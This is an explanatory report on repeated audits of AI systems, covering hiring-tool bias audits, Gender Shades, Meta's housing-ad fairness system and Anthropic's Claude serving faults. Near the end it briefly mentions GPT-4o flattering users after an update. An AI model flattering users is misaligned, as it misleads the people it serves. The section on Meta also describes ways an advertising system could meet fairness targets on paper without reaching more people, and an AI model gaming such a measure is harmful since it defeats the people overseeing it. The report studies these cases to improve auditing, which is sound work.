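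Missing information about applicants is an even more common problem. In 83% of the audits, some applicants had no recorded race or sex, and in several audits these applicants outnumbered those whose details were known. Galdon Clavell and González Sendino (2025), who built software to carry out these audits, also name data reliability as a concern in *What we learned while automating bias detection in AI hiring systems*.

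Gerchick and colleagues calculated how much the missing applicants could matter. If a group has *n* known applicants, of whom *s* were selected, and *x* applicants have no recorded group, the group's true selection rate lies between two limits:

s / (n + x) ≤ true rate ≤ (s + x) / (n + x)

The lower limit assumes that all the unrecorded applicants belonged to the group and that the tool rejected them, while the upper limit assumes that it selected them.

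For example, a tool selects 500 of 1,000 men and 450 of 1,000 women, an impact ratio of 0.9. Another 300 applicants did not state their sex. If they were all women and the tool rejected them all, the women's selection rate would be 450 out of 1,300, or about 35%, and the ratio would drop to 0.69. If it selected all 300 instead, the women's rate would be 58%, higher than the men's.

On this calculation, 70% of the published ratios could really be below 0.8. Gerchick and colleagues accept that this is a worst case, since the missing applicants are unlikely to all belong to one group. When they assumed that the missing applicants had the same mix of groups as the known ones, the share that could be below 0.8 fell to 28%. Even 28% is too large a share for readers to treat a ratio just above 0.8 as a pass.

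The audits did report some poor results. Gerchick and colleagues found at least one ratio below 0.8 in 53% of audits, while the earlier study found nine such ratios out of 386. Much of the difference arises because the first figure is a share of audits and the second is a share of ratios. If 2.3% of ratios are low and they fall at random, about 42% of audits with 23 ratios each will contain at least one. The later collection is also larger and covers another year. All the low ratios came from comparisons by race, alone or combined with sex.

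Companies sometimes claimed more than their audits could support. One vendor said its audit had ensured its screening features were "not influenced by any biases", although the public version omitted the number of applicants in each group. One auditor said tools had "passed" even when most applicants' details were missing. Gerchick and colleagues found no published audit in which that auditor had failed a tool.

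### Yearly audits of large platforms

The European Commission names the online platforms and search engines that must follow the strictest rules of the EU's Digital Services Act, based on whether they have at least 45 million monthly users in the EU. This avoids the problem of employers deciding for themselves whether a law applies, and anyone can see when a named platform or search engine has not published an audit. *Auditing a Dutch Public Sector Risk Profiling Algorithm* (2025) compares the Act's annual independent audits, required since 2024, with New York's, and notes that laws do not always require auditors' reports to be public.

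The Act does require publication, although platforms may remove confidential information. The auditor must give an opinion on whether the platform complied, not just a table of ratios. The opinion can be positive, positive with comments, or negative. Unless it is positive, the auditor must recommend changes, and the platform has one month to say what it will do or explain why it won't follow the advice. New York's law has no equivalent step.

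These legal duties don't show how rigorous the audits are. The platform still pays for its own audit, as New York employers do. Groves and colleagues found that the management consultancies offering audits under the Act were not doing any under the New York law. Two consultancies may test the same duty in different ways, so a platform that goes from a negative opinion one year to a positive one the next may have improved or may only have had an easier test. Readers can tell which happened only if both reports describe the tests in enough detail for someone else to repeat them.

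## Do repeated audits find problems and get them fixed?

Repeated audits have found faults, and companies have repaired some of them. It is much harder to show that a company made a repair because of an audit, or that the people affected ended up better off.

### What would count as evidence?

Suppose the airline's auditor regrades a sample of refund answers every quarter. Four results would show that the work is worth its cost:

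- Detection: the auditor finds faults that are real, not false alarms.
- Speed: the auditor finds them before passengers' complaints would have revealed them.
- Repair: the airline corrects the fault, and somebody who did not make the repair confirms that it worked.
- Lasting benefit: passengers receive the refunds they are owed, and still do a year later.

Raji and colleagues treat what happens after an audit as a separate part of its design, because a company can ignore the results and leave the problems unfixed. A company can also use a good result to deflect other criticism. For example, the facial recognition company Clearview AI claimed that its system was 100% accurate for every demographic group, citing a method used by the American Civil Liberties Union, while it faced legal action over how it had collected its photographs.

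An improvement after an audit may also be due to chance. Suppose the airline sorts refund questions into 20 topics, and the assistant gets 1% of answers wrong on every topic. If the auditor checks 400 answers per topic, the average topic will show 4 errors, but the worst will typically show about 8. If staff then work only on the worst topic and their work has no effect, that topic will still probably show about 4 errors next quarter, and the work will seem to have halved the errors.

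Comparing audited systems with similar unaudited ones helps to rule out both this and general progress in the industry. If errors fall from 4% to 2% in audited systems and from 4% to 3% in the others, auditing probably accounts for about half of the improvement in the audited systems. The comparison is most reliable if researchers choose at random which systems to audit, much as researchers assigned industrial plants at random in the Gujarat pollution experiment. None of the AI cases below used random assignment. Rao and colleagues report that practitioners have repeatedly asked for guidance on field studies and incident monitoring, both of which could supply better evidence.

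### Face analysis, before and after publicity

In 2017 the Gender Shades audit tested commercial software that guesses a person's gender from a photograph. It used the Pilot Parliaments Benchmark, a set of photographs with similar numbers of men and women and of darker and lighter skin types. Gender Shades was published in February 2018 and named the three companies that made the software: IBM, Microsoft and Megvii, which sells Face++.

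*Actionable Auditing* (Raji and Buolamwini, 2019) describes a second test, run in August 2018 on the same photographs. It covered new versions of the three named companies' products, as well as products from Amazon and Kairos that the first audit had not examined.

| Company | Named in the first audit? | Overall error, 2017 | Overall error, 2018 | Gap between groups, 2017 | Gap between groups, 2018 |
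|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| IBM | Yes | 12.1% | 4.4% | 34.4 points | 16.7 points |
| Microsoft | Yes | 6.2% | 0.5% | 20.8 points | 1.5 points |
| Megvii (Face++) | Yes | 9.9% | 1.6% | 33.7 points | 3.6 points |
| Amazon | No | Not tested | 8.7% | Not tested | 31.4 points |
| Kairos | No | Not tested | 6.6% | Not tested | 22.5 points |

The gap is the difference between a product's error rates for the groups it handled worst and best, usually darker-skinned women and lighter-skinned men. At the named companies, error rates for darker-skinned women fell by 17.7 to 30.4 percentage points.

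Several details suggest that the audit contributed to these improvements. The auditors sent the companies their results in December 2017, and all three released new versions within about seven months. IBM and Microsoft mentioned Gender Shades when they announced theirs. The largest improvements were for the group that the audit had highlighted. The auditors had also named several competitors at once, so each company had a reason not to be the last to respond.

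Nobody tested Amazon or Kairos in 2017, so the comparison does not prove that the audit caused the improvements. Amazon's overall error might have stayed at 8.7%, or it might have fallen to that level from 16% without any audit, which would be about as large an improvement as the named companies made. The auditors had chosen the three named companies partly for their market share, so those companies may have differed from the other two in ways that affected how quickly they improved. Kairos had also responded publicly to the first audit, so the publicity had reached it too. Chance is a less likely explanation, since the gaps at all three named companies shrank by more than 17 points.

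The companies' software might also have improved more on this test than in real use. The auditors had not given the companies the photographs, but the companies could have rebuilt the set from information in the published paper. IBM's figures show why someone outside the company should check a repair. IBM reported an error rate of 3.46% for darker-skinned women, whereas Raji and Buolamwini measured 16.97%. IBM had counted only the answers in which its software was at least 99% confident.

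A later audit, *Saving Face* (2020), adds some evidence that publicity has an effect. By then Amazon had also been through a public audit of gender classification and had released a new version. For both Amazon and Microsoft, the gaps between groups were smaller on gender classification than on other face-analysis tasks. Companies may therefore fix only what auditors have publicised, although gender classification may also be easier than the other tasks. NIST also found that some groups were far more likely to be misidentified, but that was on a different task, matching two photographs of a face.

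It is less clear whether the people affected benefited. IBM built a dataset to make its software more accurate, using photographs from Flickr without the consent of the people in them. In June 2020 IBM withdrew from the facial recognition market, Amazon paused police use of its product for at least a year, and Microsoft said it would not sell the technology to US police until there was a federal law governing it. These decisions probably protected people more than better gender classification did, but they followed widespread protests over racial equality, so they cannot be credited entirely to the audits.

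### Meta's housing adverts

When a landlord advertises a flat on Facebook, Meta's software decides which eligible users see the advert. The software can favour one race or sex even if the landlord has not asked it to. Meta changed its advertising tools after a 2019 settlement with a fair-housing group. *External Evaluation of Discrimination Mitigation Efforts in Meta's Ad Delivery* (Imana, Shen and colleagues, 2025) cites an outside audit that found two of the tools were still biased after those changes.

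One of them was Special Ad Audience, which Meta stopped using for housing adverts under a further settlement with the US government in June 2022. According to the Justice Department's *United States v. Meta Platforms, Inc., f/k/a Facebook, Inc. (S.D.N.Y.)*, Meta paid a penalty of $115,054, the legal maximum, and agreed to build a Variance Reduction System to make the audience for each housing advert more representative. The two sides agreed numerical targets in January 2023, and the Justice Department said court oversight would last until 27 June 2026.

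In the settlement, variance means the share of an advert's views that would have to move between groups to match the eligible audience. Meta weights that audience by how many adverts of any kind each person has recently seen. If men should receive 50% of the views but receive 40%, the variance is 10%. The targets specify how many housing adverts must have a variance of no more than 10% or 5%.

Meta proposed and pays the reviewer, the consulting firm Guidehouse, with the Justice Department's consent. Guidehouse examines a report from Meta every four months. These are the results for May to August 2024, from Guidehouse's *VRS Compliance Metrics Verification* (2024):

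| Variance allowed | Target, adverts with at least 300 views | Result | Target, adverts with more than 1,000 views | Result |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Sex, 10% | 90.2% | 93.7% | 91.7% | 95.1% |
| Sex, 5% | 78.3% | 86.3% | 84.5% | 89.0% |
| Estimated race, 10% | 80.1% | 83.8% | 81.0% | 85.5% |
| Estimated race, 5% | 56.8% | 64.0% | 61.0% | 68.8% |

This was the fifth review. The first had also confirmed that Meta met its targets, and Meta's *An Update on Our Ads Fairness Efforts* (2023) presented this as a step towards fairer advertising.

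Guidehouse recalculated Meta's percentages and found no difference. It also tested Meta's method on artificial data. The results were sensitive to how Meta estimates race from surnames and locations, but Guidehouse accepted Meta's approach as consistent with common practice.

These checks leave a large gap because Guidehouse works from totals that Meta supplies, has no access to Meta's internal data and runs no test adverts. An exact match therefore shows that Meta did the calculation correctly, but not that the totals it started from were right. Guidehouse also receives no information about what advertisers pay.

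### Did meeting the target improve access?

Imana and colleagues identify three ways Meta could meet the targets without giving more people a chance to see an advert. The first is to show it repeatedly to the same people, because the targets are based on views. Suppose the eligible audience is split equally between men and women. If an advert is shown once to each of 100 men and 100 times to one woman, each sex accounts for 100 views and the variance is zero.

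Meta could also leave its largest adverts uncorrected, because each advert counts equally towards the targets, whether it has 1,000 views or a million. Imana and colleagues estimated the possible effect from 32,867 political adverts, since comparable data on housing adverts was not public. If a platform exempted the largest 19% of adverts, as the 81% target allows, about 79% of all views would be of uncorrected adverts. This estimate is not evidence that Meta does this.

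Finally, Meta could show the advert to fewer people in the favoured group without showing it to more people in the other group, which is called levelling down.

Imana and colleagues tested the correction in practice by running 36 pairs of adverts, with the correction switched on for only one advert in each pair. The adverts in a pair were otherwise identical, and each ran for 24 hours on a budget of $20. Because Meta requires advertisers to label housing adverts, they advertised other things, including a hair product, golf and university courses, and labelled one advert in each pair as housing to activate the correction. They showed the two adverts to separate but similar groups of people so that the two would not compete with each other.

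The system made audiences more balanced by race. In all 18 pairs that measured race, the estimated variance was above 10% without the system and below 10% with it, including 15 pairs where it was below 5% with the system. Differences by sex were already small in most pairs.

This result is partly circular. Outsiders cannot see Meta's baseline, so Imana and colleagues estimated it from the average audience of the corrected adverts, which naturally puts those adverts close to it. But the corrected adverts also had similar audiences whatever they advertised, which is what the system should achieve.

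On average, the corrected adverts reached 9.8% fewer people, and the cost per person reached rose by 12.0%. The bidding process probably explains both changes. Adverts compete in an automatic auction each time a user could see one, and the system raises or lowers an advert's bid depending on which group it needs to reach. Higher bids use up the budget faster, and lower bids miss cheap views.

The hair-product advert reached fewer people in both groups in four of the six pairs. That advert tended to reach Black women more than other people, so the correction was supposed to reduce their share of the audience. An advert that usually reached mostly white people might give a different result, and $20 adverts may not represent large housing campaigns. The experiment therefore shows that levelling down can happen, but not how often it happens to people looking for homes.

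Meta has voluntarily extended the system to job and credit adverts, where it has no legally binding targets. The researchers ran the hair-product advert under each label. Black users made up 60–65% of the audience without the system, 43–44% with the housing label, and 55–60% with the job or credit labels. The voluntary version appeared to be much weaker, though the test used only one advert and three audiences.

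Imana and colleagues also tried splitting an advert's budget instead of adjusting its bids. This reached more people in every group than Meta's system did, and at a lower cost, so making delivery fairer did not have to reduce reach. The official reviews could confirm that Meta met the target, but they could not have revealed this problem because they did not measure the number of different people reached or the cost. Neither the reviews nor the experiment measured whether anyone found a home.

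A newer settlement gives the auditor more to do after finding a fault. In August 2026 a court approved an agreement between Meta and 29 states over alleged harm to children and teenagers. According to Hunton's *Court Approves Meta Settlement With 29 States Over Alleged Harms* (2026), Meta and a committee of the states will choose the auditor together. The auditor will publish summaries and review Meta's plans for correcting any serious failure to comply. The agreement also limits teenagers to two hours a day by default. An auditor could confirm that Meta had introduced this limit, but measuring whether it helped teenagers would take a separate study.

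### Recommendations on YouTube and TikTok

Auditors of recommendation systems have compared results over time, but without an untouched platform as a control. *An Audit of Misinformation Filter Bubbles on YouTube* (2022) repeated part of an earlier audit by Hussein and colleagues. A filter bubble forms when a platform keeps offering people more of what they have already watched. Simulated users watched videos that promoted misinformation, and the researchers labelled the videos YouTube then offered them.

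YouTube had changed its policies since the first audit, so the researchers expected misinformation to appear less often. They found little improvement.

That result is a good reason to doubt that the new policies solved the problem, but it doesn't show that they had no effect. People constantly upload new videos, and misinformation might have become more common on YouTube without the changes. A fall in misinformation would have been just as hard to interpret, since interest in a conspiracy theory can fade for reasons unrelated to YouTube's policies. The TikTok re-audit by Mosnar and colleagues had the same difficulty.

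A platform could make a fairer comparison by first introducing a new policy for a random half of its users. Auditors could then run simulated accounts in both halves during the same week, with the same videos available to each. This requires the platform's cooperation, whereas Imana and colleagues could switch Meta's correction on and off themselves by changing a label.

### Three faults in Claude

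Quality faults in language models also let us compare a company's own checks with its users as ways of finding problems. Anthropic's *A postmortem of three recent issues* (2025) gives the dates for three faults in how the company served its Claude models, which made some answers worse in August and September 2025.

| Cause | Began | Fixed | Effect |
|---|---|---|---|
| Some Sonnet 4 requests went to servers set up for much longer inputs | 5 August | Fix released on 4 September, complete on all platforms by 18 September | Worse answers, often for the rest of a conversation |
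| A wrong setting on servers using Google's TPU chips | 25 August | 2 September | Thai or Chinese characters in English answers; obvious errors in code |
| A software change exposed a hidden bug | 25 August | 4 September for Haiku 3.5; 12 September for Opus 3 | The most likely next token sometimes disappeared from the options |

Users began to complain in early August, but Anthropic could not distinguish these complaints from the usual ones. It began investigating in late August, about three weeks after the first fault appeared, when the complaints became more frequent and persistent. Its public log, *Model output quality* (2025), records the incident as resolved on 17 September.

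Anthropic normally checked changes with benchmarks, safety evaluations and performance measurements. Engineers also spot-checked them and released them to a small group first. These checks missed the faults, partly because Claude often recovers from an isolated mistake and still completes the task. Anthropic also says it relied too heavily on evaluations whose results varied a lot by chance. Its privacy rules made the faults harder to investigate, because engineers could not freely read conversations that users had not reported.

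The first fault initially affected 0.8% of Sonnet 4 requests. On 29 August, a routine change in how Anthropic distributed requests among its servers made the fault worse, and two days later it peaked at 16% of requests. Complaints rose sharply on 29 August, but staff did not immediately connect them with the change. About 30% of people who used Claude Code, Anthropic's programming tool, during the period had at least one message sent to the wrong kind of server.

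A fault that affects so few requests barely changes the overall rate of bad answers, so it helps to test each kind of server separately. Suppose 5% of answers are normally bad, and the wrong server doubles this to 10%. If 0.8% of requests go to the wrong server, the overall rate rises only from 5% to 5.04%. An auditor would need to grade about 4.7 million answers from before the change and as many from after it to have an 80% chance of noticing. If the auditor tested the two kinds of server separately, about 440 answers from each would be enough.

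The third fault came from an attempted repair. In December 2024, engineers added a workaround for a bug that sometimes discarded the most likely next token. In August 2025, they removed the workaround because they believed they had fixed the underlying cause. Removing it exposed a second bug, which appeared only under certain conditions. The same prompt could work on one request and fail on the next, so a single successful retest would not have shown that the repair was safe.

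Anthropic said it had developed evaluations that more reliably distinguish working versions from broken ones, and that it would start running quality evaluations continuously on the systems that serve customers. It also added a test for unexpected characters and promised better tools for investigating users' reports while protecting their privacy. These steps address the causes it found, but its account includes no later test of whether they led to problems being detected sooner.

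Users detected these problems better than Anthropic's evaluations did, but complaints can also rise when nothing is wrong, and Anthropic's account doesn't include how often that happens. The account also comes from the company that made the mistakes, and nobody independent confirmed its figures.

### Complaints about Claude Code in 2026

Users again noticed a problem in spring 2026. InfoQ's *Anthropic Traces Six Weeks of Claude Code Quality Complaints* (2026) reports that Anthropic had made three unrelated changes to its products in March and April. Each affected different users at different times, so users' reports did not point to a single cause.

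On 26 March, Anthropic began deleting the model's older reasoning from Claude Code sessions that had been idle for more than an hour, so that Claude Code would respond faster when people returned. The software should have done this once, but a bug made it repeat the deletion at every turn for the rest of the session (Willison, 2026). Claude became forgetful and repetitive.

Anthropic's *An update on recent Claude Code quality reports* says all three faults were resolved by 20 April, so this one lasted at most 25 days. Anthropic reset subscribers' usage limits as compensation and promised stricter quality controls, according to The Decoder's *Anthropic confirms Claude Code problems and promises stricter quality controls*.

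The models and the API worked normally throughout, so an auditor who tested only those would have found nothing wrong, even with the more sensitive evaluations Anthropic had announced the previous September. To catch the deletion bug, a test would have had to use Claude Code itself, leave a session idle for over an hour and then continue for several turns. Anthropic can now add that case to its stored tests, but the next fault may depend on a different feature.

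OpenAI noticed GPT-4o's flattery within a weekend, much faster than Anthropic traced either set of faults. This does not show that OpenAI had better monitoring, because the GPT-4o update changed the model's behaviour for ChatGPT users in general, while each of Anthropic's faults affected only some requests or some kinds of session. Companies could make such comparisons more useful by publishing the dates when each fault began, when somebody first reported it, when staff confirmed it and when the repair reached all users.

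Complaints reveal only faults that users can see. A user who sees Thai characters in an English answer knows something is wrong, but a Facebook user does not know which housing adverts Meta's software has withheld. To find unequal treatment, somebody has to compare groups of people, as the auditors of face analysis and housing adverts did.
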